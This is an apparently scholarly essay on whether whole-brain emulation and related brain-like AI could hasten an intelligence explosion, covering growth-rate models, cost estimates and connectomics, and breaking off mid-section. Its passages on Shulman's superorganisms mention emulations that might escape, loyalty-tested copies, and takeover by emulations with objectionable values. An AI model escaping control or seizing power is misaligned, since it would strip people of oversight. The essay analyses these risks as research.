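# Would making machines more humanlike, through brain emulation and related methods, raise existential risk by speeding up an intelligence explosion?

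## What emulation is, and how it could bear on an intelligence explosion

Whole-brain emulation, informally called uploading, is proposed software that would reproduce the workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would, over years as well as seconds. It is the most literal of several ways to make a machine humanlike, and people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about it. Some hope that a machine that reproduces a human mind would have human values, and so would be safer to make powerful than one designed from scratch. Others expect emulation, or merely the research toward it, to hasten an intelligence explosion, a rapid growth in machine intelligence that feeds on itself because machines do the work of improving machines. They fear this could end in human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The risk of either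 is called existential risk.

### From a brain to a program

The usual definitions come from *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap that Sandberg and Bostrom of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute wrote after a workshop with specialists in neuroscience, scanning and computing. The roadmap divides emulation into scanning a brain, translating the scan into a model, and running the model.

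Scanning a brain would destroy it. Technicians would preserve the brain chemically, cut it into pieces small enough to image, and scan the pieces finely enough to show individual synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. The workshop's consensus was that this would require a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres.

Translation is mostly image processing. Software has to correct distortions, follow each cell from slice to slice, find the synapses and estimate the properties that govern how each cell behaves. The core of the resulting database is a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. A connectome alone is not enough to work out how the neurons behave. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, note that electron microscopy captures very little of the molecular detail, such as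 receptor types and ion channels, that sets the strength of a synapse or the excitability of a cell.

Finally a computer steps the model forward in time, along with a simulated body and possibly a simulated environment.

Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that engineers could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence, because a full inventory of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part changes state from moment to moment would be enough for intelligence to emerge. They add that in practice engineers would need some understanding of brain function, both to know which data matter and to test what they have built. This matters here because an AI developer could put an understanding of how brains work to other uses.

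The plan also assumes that an emulation can leave out detail below some level. Sandberg and Bostrom call this assumption scale separation, meaning that above that level, the behaviour of the larger parts does not depend sensitively on the smaller ones, much as the logic of a computer program does not depend on the exact currents in the chip. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants placed the level somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

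### Emulating and simulating

In ordinary speech the two words are interchangeable. Sandberg and Bostrom separate them: a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation reproduces the internal causal process that leads to those results. A footnote in the roadmap makes this precise. Let a system have a state $x(t)$ that changes by a rule $f$ under inputs $I$, and let it produce outputs through a function $g$:

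$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t)).$$

A second system has its own state $X$, rule $F$ and output function $G$. It simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first if, in addition, $F = f$, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

Read strictly, the definition excludes brains, because they very plausibly contain chaotic dynamics that would soon make two almost identical copies diverge. But brains are also noisy, and people remain themselves despite the noise. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's error be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulation that meets this standard will do something the original might have done, though not necessarily what the original would have done.

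The roadmap ranks levels of success in brain emulation. The lowest are a parts list, a complete scan and a database that combines the two, none of which is yet an emulation. The next is a model that shows activity typical of the species, such as slow-wave sleep. Above that is an emulation with the full range of human behaviour and the full human capacity to learn, followed by an emulation of an individual, which keeps most of that brain's memories and skills. At a still higher level, an emulation could fill a social role, for example by performing all the tasks of some human job. The roadmap also includes levels for consciousness and personal identity but does not examine them. An argument about an intelligence explosion can mostly leave them out, because it depends on what the emulation can do.

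### Copying, borrowing and imitating

Whole-brain emulation copies one brain. A project that gets only part of the way produces a partial brain emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom use that term for emulations of subsystems or small volumes of the brain. Critics of emulation research use it more broadly, for any software that reproduces some of what makes a brain intelligent without reproducing the whole person, and for the knowledge needed to write such software. The broad sense is more useful for assessing risk, because an accurate account of how a patch of cortex learns could greatly help someone building an intelligent machine, even if it filled only a few pages and described no particular person.

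A second method produces brain-like AI, which Bostrom calls neuromorphic AI, by borrowing the brain's principles without copying any one brain. Its builders want to take from the brain a method of learning or of organising memory. Conventional AI is AI that people design and train without brain data, such as today's large language models. The distinction is somewhat blurred, because the artificial neural networks in those models descend from simplified models of neurons. But *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the same project as Zanichelli and colleagues' report, calls modern AI architectures fundamentally different from brains despite the shared vocabulary.

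The remaining method is behavioural imitation, which means training a machine to reproduce what people say and do without copying how their brains produce it. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. It could write convincingly in the diarist's style and express the diarist's opinions. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, so the diary model is a simulation under the roadmap's definitions.

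These categories overlap. A large language model is built conventionally, yet much of its training consists of imitating human text. People also use the term "emulation" loosely. In the discussion beneath an online essay, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, one participant describes language models as a kind of low-fidelity emulation of what people already know. Language models don't emulate anyone in the stricter sense, but the remark contains a useful distinction between what a person knows and how a person works out something new. Imitation has been an easy way to capture what people know. An intelligence explosion depends on the ability to work out new things, and whether imitation also yields that ability is a separate question.

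### Cases on the border

Suppose a laboratory copies every synapse of a brain perfectly but does not know how synapses change. The copy can process what it sees and hears, but it cannot learn, because it lacks the update rules, which govern how neurons and their connections change over minutes to weeks. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, calls this a frozen-weights approximation and estimates that it might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. According to the memo, most demonstrations of brain emulation so far, and most estimates of its feasibility, concern copies of this kind.

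Definitions of emulation differ on whether the model must be able to learn. According to the online summary of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a minimal brain emulation must cover approximately all neurons, respect an accurate map of the synapses, represent the diversity of cell types, treat each neuron as at least a simple point unit, and operate at the timescale of neuronal spikes. Learning is not on that list, so a copy that cannot learn could qualify. It would fail on Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder, where full learning capacity is required before likeness to any individual. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* sets a similar standard even for a worm, whose simulation should keep behaving like a real worm over time without accumulating errors.

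The stricter standard is better for a question about intelligence explosions, because research takes months and consists largely of learning from what went wrong. A frozen copy could perhaps get by on written notes, as language models with fixed weights do in long tasks, but nobody knows whether a human brain could work like that. In the discussion of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, one participant wonders what a human who lasts thirty seconds would add to a modern AI. A frozen copy should be grouped with the partial brain emulations, however good the scan.

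Compressed emulations are harder to classify. An emulation that tracks every synapse would be expensive to run, so its owners might train an ordinary neural network to do what the emulation does, which machine-learning researchers call distillation. Whether the result is still an emulation depends on what the network learned from. If the trainers matched it to the activity of each brain region, spike by spike, it reproduces the original's causal organisation at the level of regions and could arguably be called an emulation. If they matched only speech and action, it is behavioural imitation, copied from an emulation instead of a living person. The memo's guess is that distillation could capture the next few seconds of a person's responses at modest cost. It expresses much less confidence about capturing how someone's memories and beliefs develop over months or years, since that might require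 running the original emulation for just as long to generate the training data.

No foreseeable scan will measure everything in a brain, and researchers expect to fill some of the gaps with machine learning. One version of this is innocuous. Researchers measure both the structure and the electrical behaviour of real neurons, train a model to predict the behaviour from the structure, and apply it where they have only structure. Zanichelli and colleagues favour this approach for mammalian brains, and there is some evidence for it in mouse cortex, where the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength. The learned component estimates a biological quantity, and it can be wrong in the way that any measurement can.

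The other version trains the missing parts until the whole system performs well. Many different mechanisms could produce good performance, and nothing steers the training toward the one the brain uses. The resulting system might resemble the original for half a minute, then drift as a nonhuman learning process takes over. Such a system is a hybrid of partial brain emulation and conventional AI, even if it has a person's name. Of the three cases, this one seems the most likely to arise in practice and the most likely to be mislabelled.

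### Explosion and catastrophe

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) argued that a machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity would also surpass humans at designing machines, and so could design machines that were better than itself. Those machines could do the same in turn, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

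Good believed that the designers of the first such machine would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both, so the idea of an intelligence explosion was linked to the brain from the beginning. His argument does not establish how fast the process would go, or that it could start only with a machine that outperforms every human at everything. Machines that did enough of the work of improving machines could set off the same feedback earlier.

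Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as a threat either to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to destroy, drastically and for good, its potential for a desirable future. He distinguishes four classes:

- human extinction;
- permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity;
- flawed realization, in which it reaches maturity in a form that is irremediably bad;
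- subsequent ruination, in which it reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them.

A permanent loss of control to machines could fall under the first class or the third. By "humanity" Bostrom means Earth-originating intelligent life, whatever its biology, and one of his estimates of what is at stake is 10⁵⁴ subjective life-years lived by emulated human brains. Whether a future full of emulations would be a catastrophe therefore depends on what that future is like.

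An intelligence explosion and an existential catastrophe are therefore separate events, and an argument that the first would lead to the second needs a further premise. That premise could be that the machines would not care about what people care about. Another is that they would at first, but would then undergo value drift, a change in what a mind cares about as it is edited, selected or left to develop. A third is that capability control, which means limiting what a machine can do as opposed to shaping what it wants, would fail to contain them.

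### Three claims

"Brain emulation could cause an intelligence explosion" can mean at least three things. The most familiar is that a finished emulation would start one:

1. A whole-brain emulation of a capable researcher could do that researcher's work, including work on machine intelligence.
2. The emulation is software, so its owners could copy it, edit it, and run it faster where the hardware allows.
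3. With enough copies, speed or editing, emulations would improve machine intelligence faster than human researchers can, and each improvement would speed up the next.
4. Therefore a finished emulation would start an intelligence explosion.

A different claim concerns the road to emulation, and it can hold even if nobody ever completes one. In the discussion of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* it takes this form: a project that ends with a true human emulation must, at some earlier point, have put new capabilities into a computer, where AI developers could take them and train on them. Bostrom's term for such a link, by which progress on one technology brings another with it, is technology coupling. Spelled out:

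1. Research toward emulation advances by degrees, so partial brain emulations will exist well before whole ones.
2. Some of them will capture part of what makes brains intelligent, for instance the way the cortex learns.
3. AI developers can use such a part without the rest, because they have no need of a particular person's memories or character.
4. Developers will get hold of it, through publications, through hiring, or simply because they have learned that it is possible.
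5. Therefore research toward emulation would make other AI powerful sooner than it would otherwise have been, and before any emulation is complete.

If this second argument is right, the first may never apply, because some other AI could start the intelligence explosion before an emulation exists.

The last claim is about pace. An explosion can come early and unfold over decades, or come late and be over in months, and it is the months that would leave people little time to notice mistakes and correct them. The argument for suddenness depends on which ingredient of emulation arrives last:

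1. Computing power may go on growing while something else, such as ignorance of the update rules, holds emulation back.
2. When researchers supply the missing piece, there will then be a hardware overhang: computing power already in place that a new kind of software could use at once.
3. Emulations, or AI built from the same discoveries, could therefore run in great numbers or at high speed from the start, with no wait for factories to make more chips.
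4. Therefore an explosion reached this way would be more sudden than one in which software and hardware had improved side by side.

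## Could a finished brain emulation start an intelligence explosion?

Running an emulated researcher faster, copying it or editing it would each increase the amount of research done. But an intelligence explosion also requires each round of improvement to make the next one come sooner.

### Running faster

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion, either of which could happen without the other. In a speed explosion, machines no smarter than people design faster processors, move onto them, and so design the next generation sooner. He borrows the arithmetic from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. If computing speed doubles with every two years of the designers' work, and the designers run on the newest hardware, the doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, then three months. Infinitely many doublings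 would fit into four years, although the laws of physics would stop the process at some point.

A finished emulation is better suited to a speed explosion. Running at ten times the speed of a brain, it would have the same ideas in a tenth of the time. But Yudkowsky's series counts only thinking time. Emulated engineers would still have to wait for new processors to be built, and Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) observe in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that hardware improvements typically depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. For this reason, recent work on intelligence explosions concentrates on software, where a better program can replace a worse one almost at once.

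Chalmers argues for an intelligence explosion in three steps: there will be AI of at least human level, soon afterwards AI more intelligent than any human, and soon after that superintelligence. He defines superintelligence as intelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Emulation supports the first step because the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to emulate it, and an emulation that reproduced human behaviour would count as AI.

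Emulation gives much less support to the next step, which Chalmers bases on the idea of an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning is probably extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Ordinary reproduction isn't, because parents can't make their children more intelligent by getting better at reproducing. Emulation has the same problem, because making an already accurate copy more accurate only brings it closer to the original.

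Chalmers still expects emulation to help. Emulated researchers running on fast hardware or working in large groups might find an extendible method much sooner than people would. Engineers might also modify the emulations, or learn enough from them about cognition to build something better. But in each case, the greater intelligence has to come from a method other than emulation itself.

### Copying

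Copying is the mechanism that requires the least understanding of how an emulation works. A laboratory could train one excellent emulated researcher and then make a thousand copies. This adds more thinkers rather than making each one think faster, a distinction Yudkowsky also draws in *New report*, an outline of his work on the microeconomics of intelligence explosions. A thousand copies can try a thousand ideas at once, but they cannot start on the fifth step of a proof before one of them has finished the fourth.

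Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers what copies could do if they also shared an aim. He uses "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's purposes by being deleted. Human productivity varies greatly with fatigue, distraction and boredom, so the owners could save an emulation's state at its best moment, start a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterward. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. For longer jobs, the owners would save new states along the way, after the emulation had absorbed the relevant material. An emulation that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape, but one that regarded losing a day's memories as no worse than forgetting a drunken evening might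 accept deletion.

Shared aims would also make large teams easier to run. The owners could test one emulation's loyalties exhaustively, copy it, and replace each copy before experience changed those loyalties. Such a team would need little supervision and few contracts. Shulman points out that the same technique could be used to staff an ideologically uniform army, bureaucracy and police force. He thinks this makes a takeover by emulations with objectionable values more likely, though it would also let rival powers enforce agreements they could not otherwise trust. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, reads the paper as a supporting argument for the view that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world.

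Hanson's own account of emulations, developed at length in The Age of Em (2016), is about economic growth and does not depend on emulations becoming more intelligent. Investors today can build more machines but can't manufacture skilled workers, and emulation would remove that limit. As Shulman explains the reasoning, somebody profits by making another copy as long as a skilled emulation earns more than the rent on its hardware. Copying pushes wages down and hardware rents up until emulations earn just enough to pay for their computing. Most human workers then cannot live on the going wage, and the economy might double every few weeks or less. A small advantage in productivity decides which emulations can pay the rent, so those that accept deletion would tend to displace those that don't.

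An economy that doubled every few weeks would be a drastic change, but rapid growth in output is not in itself an intelligence explosion. It would become one only if enough of the new labour went into improving minds and the resulting gains were large enough to sustain further improvement.

### Editing and selecting

Shulman calls the gain from copying workers at their peak a one-time multiplier, and expects more from cumulative experiments. The owners could give thousands or millions of copies different kinds of education, test them, and use the best performers as the template for the next generation. They could do the same with changes to the emulation software that mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic variation. Most such changes would leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, but the owners could keep, combine and build on the few that helped.

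Selection could turn emulation into one of Chalmers's extendible methods, because it requires only a way to tell which minds are better, not an explanation of why. Evolution produced human brains without such an explanation. Selecting for ability could cause value drift. Even owners who ignored that danger would need months of an edited researcher's subjective time to test it seriously, because research ability takes that long to assess.

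### When improvement feeds on itself

Economists who study innovation have a standard way to ask whether such gains compound. Let $A$ be the level of software, measured so that when $A$ doubles, a fixed stock of chips does twice as much research. Let $L$ be research labour. Software then improves at the proportional rate

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = c\,L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta},$$

where $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra researchers speed things up, and $\beta$ measures how much harder progress becomes as researchers use up the easy discoveries. If the researchers are themselves software on a fixed number of chips, $L$ rises in step with $A$, and the growth rate is proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Growth therefore accelerates only if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, or in other words if

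$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} > 1.$$

Each doubling takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. If $\beta = 1$ and $\lambda = 1.2$, the factor is about 0.87, so if the first doubling takes a year, all later doublings together take less than seven more years, however many there are. If $\lambda = 0.8$ instead, the factor is about 1.15, and the tenth doubling takes about three and a half years. In reality the doublings eventually stop, because what a chip can do is limited.

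A $\lambda$ above 1 keeps the example simple but is unrealistic, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Models usually assume that it less than doubles the rate, because researchers duplicate one another's work. Setting $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.5$ also gives an $r$ of 1.2, and each doubling then takes 0.93 times as long as the last. The value of $r$ determines whether growth accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on both exponents.

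In the equation, an emulation that runs five times faster, or always works as well as it does on its best mornings, gives research a one-time boost but doesn't change $r$. When $r$ is below 1, the boost fades, though it may be large while it lasts. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works through a case in which AI has just taken over all AI research, software is doubling every month, and $r$ is 0.7. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows throughout, but software still improves about thirtyfold in under a year.

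Chalmers made the corresponding assumption in words, as a proportionality thesis that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He saw that this could fail, since a 10% gain in intelligence might produce only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even if that sequence continued forever, no machine would be more than about 21% more intelligent than the first designer.

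### What the estimates of r say

Since nobody has an emulation to study, the estimates come from ordinary software. Researchers compare how quickly programs in a field became more efficient with how quickly the effort to improve them grew. Forethought relies largely on work by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. For computer vision, Epoch's median estimate of $r$ is 1.4, with a 5th-to-95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. The vision estimate measures how efficiently a system can be trained, but the feedback loop depends at least as much on how efficiently it can be run. Epoch also used the number of researchers as a stand-in for research effort.

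Later work has not much narrowed the uncertainty about $r$. Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. They calculate that the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half if $r$ stayed in that range after full automation and no other bottleneck slowed progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is less confident. He splits $r$ into a return for efficiency, which measures how quickly automated researchers become more efficient, and a return for capability, which measures how quickly AI takes over the tasks that only humans could do. Both must exceed 1 for an explosion. He estimates 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and 3.45 for capability, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations, ranging from none of the fifth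 with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

The split comes from whether enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, as the simple equation assumes. Tadepalli objects that this would make some number of first-year computer science students better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. In his own model, tasks that AI can't do hold back all the rest, however many copies are running. A faithful emulation of Radford would avoid this problem because it could do every intellectual task that Radford can. The case for passing the capability test on the first day is therefore stronger for a finished emulation than for any other route to automated research, though the emulation may not be efficient.

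Tadepalli's model leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that the condition for an explosion depends on how well researchers can substitute for experimental computing. If they can substitute freely, the condition is still $r > 1$. If they can't, a fixed stock of chips caps useful research however many researchers there are, and an explosion requires $\beta$ to be negative, meaning that progress gets easier over time. If $\beta$ were negative, human researchers could have set off the explosion by themselves. In an intermediate case, where computing has a fixed share $\gamma$ in producing research, $r$ must exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 2 if the share is one half. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed, because nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI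 systems. Emulations would make any shortage of chips worse by occupying some that experiments could use.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) thinks that believers in an intelligence explosion assume far too much about growth. He grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he doubts that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it exceeded ours by orders of magnitude. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that its defenders have offered only a few suggestive considerations.

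Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but only because the research effort behind each doubling grew eighteenfold. He argues that artificial researchers would face the same decline, since it comes from the problems themselves, whoever works on them.

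He is right about the decline, but the growth equation already includes it, as $\beta$. The example of chips suggests that extra labour would outweigh it. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times in 43 years, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. Those figures imply an $r$ of about 5 in the equation. If the supply of chip designers had grown as fast as the transistor count, progress would have accelerated sharply. The supply grew more slowly because more transistors didn't produce more designers, but with emulation, more computing would mean more researchers.

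Thorstad's next two objections, bottlenecks and physical limits, are harder to answer. If nine-tenths of a process can go infinitely fast and the last tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process goes only ten times faster. Factories, energy and raw materials will not all become a thousand times more productive overnight, and the size of atoms limits how small chip components can get. Chan and colleagues consider similar obstacles, including training runs that can take three months or more, and find possible ways around some of them, but they acknowledge that they lack direct evidence on how much such slow processes would slow progress overall. Forethought accepts that physical limits would end any explosion, but finds it plausible that software could improve enormously first.

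The remaining objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing behind it. Exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and the search for oil. Transistor counts rose about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. The apparent slowness depends partly on the scale used. A fixed gain in chess rating multiplies a player's odds of winning, so linear growth in ratings is exponential growth in those odds. Chalmers had already noted that almost any measure on which intelligence explodes can be rescaled into one on which it doesn't. The objection is also weak against an explosion driven by copying, because twice the computing can run twice as many emulated researchers, even if none of them is more intelligent. It is still a strong objection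 to the hope of editing emulations into superintelligence.

Chalmers defends the proportionality thesis by observing that Alan Turing was only modestly better at design than an average person, but that this was enough for him to design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that it confuses intelligence with skill at designing intelligent machines, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been cleverer than he was but unable to do what he did. This seems right, and the point about single observations also applies to the estimates of $r$, because a value above 1 in the recent past doesn't guarantee that $r$ will still be above 1 ten doublings later.

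Bostrom suggests that progress in brain emulation may be hard until the first emulation works and then suddenly become easy, as engineers simplify the neuron models to make the program run faster and scan other people to add a wider range of talent. Thorstad finds it plausible that this easy progress would last for a while, but he sees no reason to think that the improvements would be large enough, or go on long enough, to produce a superintelligence. He notes that Bostrom himself expects diminishing returns to set in.

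Together, the objections are a good reason not to be confident of a sustained explosion, but they are a much weaker reason to rule out a short one. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not prevent "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge, and a thirtyfold improvement within a year might be too fast for its supervisors to keep up with. For emulations, the size of the jump depends on how much they cost to run and how far that cost could fall.

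### What the first emulations would cost to run

The 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition gives rough numerical estimates of this. Its author worked them out with the help of an AI model, Claude, which wrote most of the appendices containing the derivations.

The memo assumes a fairly detailed model of each neuron and allows for synapses that change as the emulation learns. It estimates that a single emulation would need between 10,000 and 40,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, a processor used in AI data centres. Memory determines the number of chips. A brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and storing their current state takes petabytes, while an H100 holds 80 gigabytes. With 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each, the emulation would cost $40,000 an hour.

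The time needed for calculation and communication sets a different limit, on speed. The program has to advance in steps of a tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and at each step all the chips must finish and exchange results before any can go on. With the neurons spread over 20,000 chips, the calculations take about 11 microseconds per step. At five times the speed of a brain, each step must fit into 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 for communication. At ten times, it must fit into 10, which is too short even for the calculations. A 2024 simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics processors was much slower, running at about 1/120th of real time.

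These figures leave little of the speed explosion. A fivefold gain is valuable, but it is the kind of thing that happens once.

Copying an emulation could add more research labor than one might expect. The memo projects that the world will have computing power equal to 100 million H100s by the end of 2027, and 1% of that could run 50 emulations. If each worked at five times human speed, day and night and always well rested, together they would do about as much thinking as a thousand full-time researchers. That is a large addition to a field whose leading companies employ thousands. But running them would cost more than $17 billion a year, and the chips for each emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a current frontier language model.

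Hanson's economy could not get started at these prices. An hour of an emulation's work would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, depending on how fast it ran, compared with about $200 for a senior human professional, by the memo's estimate. Costs would have to fall by a factor of 40 to 200 before copying such a worker became profitable, although a company might still pay for a few copies of someone irreplaceable.

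Selection is the least practical method because it requires testing many edited emulations. A three-month trial of one emulation, run at five times human speed, would take 18 days and cost about $17 million. A thousand such trials would cost more than $17 billion, and Shulman imagined up to millions, most of which would fail. Shorter trials would cost less, but they would select only for traits that appear quickly.

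All of this assumes present-day hardware. Chips designed for brain emulation could change how fast an emulation can run as well as what it costs, and computing might be much cheaper if emulation arrives several decades from now.

### How cheap can a faithful copy get?

Better software could also reduce the computation an emulation needs, and whether emulations could lead an intelligence explosion depends on how much. The memo's figures already include some of these savings. A naive program would update every synapse ten thousand times a second, although neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second on average. A program can instead update a synapse only when a signal arrives and calculate exactly what happened in between, so the emulation loses no accuracy. The memo estimates that this cuts total computation by a factor of 10 to 50.

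The central estimate of 20,000 chips also relies on a riskier way to reduce the hardware needed, which is to delete many of the weakest synapses. Nobody has shown that this can be done without damaging a detailed brain simulation, so even the emulation in that estimate may be missing something that mattered to the person.

If the engineers kept all 170 trillion synapses and stored each in one byte, the emulation would still fill more than 2,000 chips, about a tenth of the central estimate. But each chip would handle ten times as many neurons, and on the memo's figures the emulation would slow to roughly the speed of a living brain. The laboratory would have ten times as many researchers, each working a fifth as fast, so its total output would only double.

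Larger gains have to come from simpler neuron models. According to the memo, a detailed neuron model takes about 100 times as much computing as a simple one. Whether a simple one is good enough depends on the level of detail at which scale separation holds, which is still unknown. If simple models are good enough, faithful emulations could need far less computing. If not, engineers who want more research from each chip will have to make the emulation less faithful, perhaps by merging neurons into larger units or distilling parts of the emulation into an ordinary network. The memo cites an estimate that $10^{15}$ operations a second might be enough to match the brain's cognitive work. That is several hundred times less than the emulation needs, but the estimate is for doing the same tasks by any method, which need not reproduce a particular person.

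An owner who only wants research done has no reason to stop modifying an emulation once it is no longer a faithful copy. After that point, the machine that improves from one generation to the next is a hybrid or a conventional AI, and the estimates of $r$ for ordinary software describe it better than anything known about brains. The emulated researchers would have started the process, which is roughly the role Chalmers gave them. How much they would add depends on whether conventional AI was already doing the same work, at a small fraction of the price, by the time the first emulation was switched on.

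## When could human brain emulation arrive?

An emulation can start the first intelligence explosion only if no other AI has already started one. Building an emulation requires scanning a brain finely enough to recover its wiring and learning the rules by which its neurons respond and change. Scanning is slow and expensive, but the methods already work on small samples. Learning some of the rules requires measurements that nobody has a good way to take.

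### Mapping the wiring

Complete connectomes exist only for very small animals. Schons counts eleven in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, his popular account of the 2025 report: nine from the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, and two from fruit flies, which have well over 100,000. Laboratories have also imaged whole brains of zebrafish larvae, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that tracing and checking continue. The largest dense reconstruction from a mouse covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, and contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest human sample is about the same size, less than a millionth of a human brain, and reviewers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

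The main expense in mapping brains has been checking the tracing software's work, because it sometimes merges two cells or splits one into pieces. Experts who corrected the human sample spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, checking a whole human brain would take about 300 billion hours, or a year of full-time work for roughly 150 million people.

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a charity that funds health research, estimated what a complete mouse connectome would take. Imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million. Human proofreading would add $7–21 billion, and the whole project might take 17 years. Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay on the route to human emulation, that these figures made the idea seem absurd to him. He now believes about $100 million and five years would be enough.

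Three recent advances changed his mind. In expansion microscopy, technicians infuse the tissue with a polymer that enlarges it about twentyfold, so a light microscope can show detail that used to require an electron microscope. E11 Bio, a research nonprofit, has developed protein barcodes that give each neuron its own colour under the microscope, which helps software match the scattered pieces of one cell. PATHFINDER, a tracing tool from Google Research, can proofread about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. At that rate, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would still take more than seven million hours, so the work would have to run in parallel, but very little of it would resemble the earlier correction by hand.

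The $100 million is a projection, since nobody has yet mapped a mammal's brain this way. It implies less than $1.50 per neuron, while Schons's own guide puts the current cost for mice at over $1,000. *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, a McGovern Institute feature in which six brain researchers at MIT discuss emulation, gives the expected wait for a mouse map as another 10 to 15 years. This longer estimate may allow for the time needed to fund and organise such a project.

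A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's. The 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition contains rough estimates for the imaging alone, at today's prices:

| Method | Microscope-years for one human brain | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 190,000 | $100 billion |
| Expansion microscopy with a standard laboratory microscope | 900,000 | no estimate |
| Expansion microscopy with much faster optics | 16,000 | $4 billion |

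The last row depends on pairing the best sample preparation with microscopes 56 times faster than the one in the middle row, which no one has done yet. Those microscopes are already in use, but at too coarse a resolution for tracing synapses. If engineers can combine the two, 16,000 microscopes could image a human brain in a year, or 3,200 in five years.

These costs exclude tracing. If a human brain cost as much per cubic millimetre as Schons projects for a mouse brain, the total would be $240 billion. The raw images would fill more than two zettabytes (two billion terabytes), although Zanichelli and colleagues note that new methods can compress such data up to 128-fold.

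Expansion microscopy can also show some of the molecular detail that matters for modelling and that electron microscopy misses. Technicians can label four to six kinds of protein with fluorescent antibodies in each imaging pass, and perhaps twenty in total with repeated staining. Each extra pass over the whole brain adds time and cost, so it helps to know beforehand which molecules matter.

### Why learning is harder to model than thinking

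Developers can train a language model, fix its weights and keep using it, but a brain stores what it learns by changing its synapses as it works. If an emulation's synapses could not change, it would retain a new fact only for as long as the burst of activity that the fact set off. An emulated scientist would forget a result from the morning by the afternoon.

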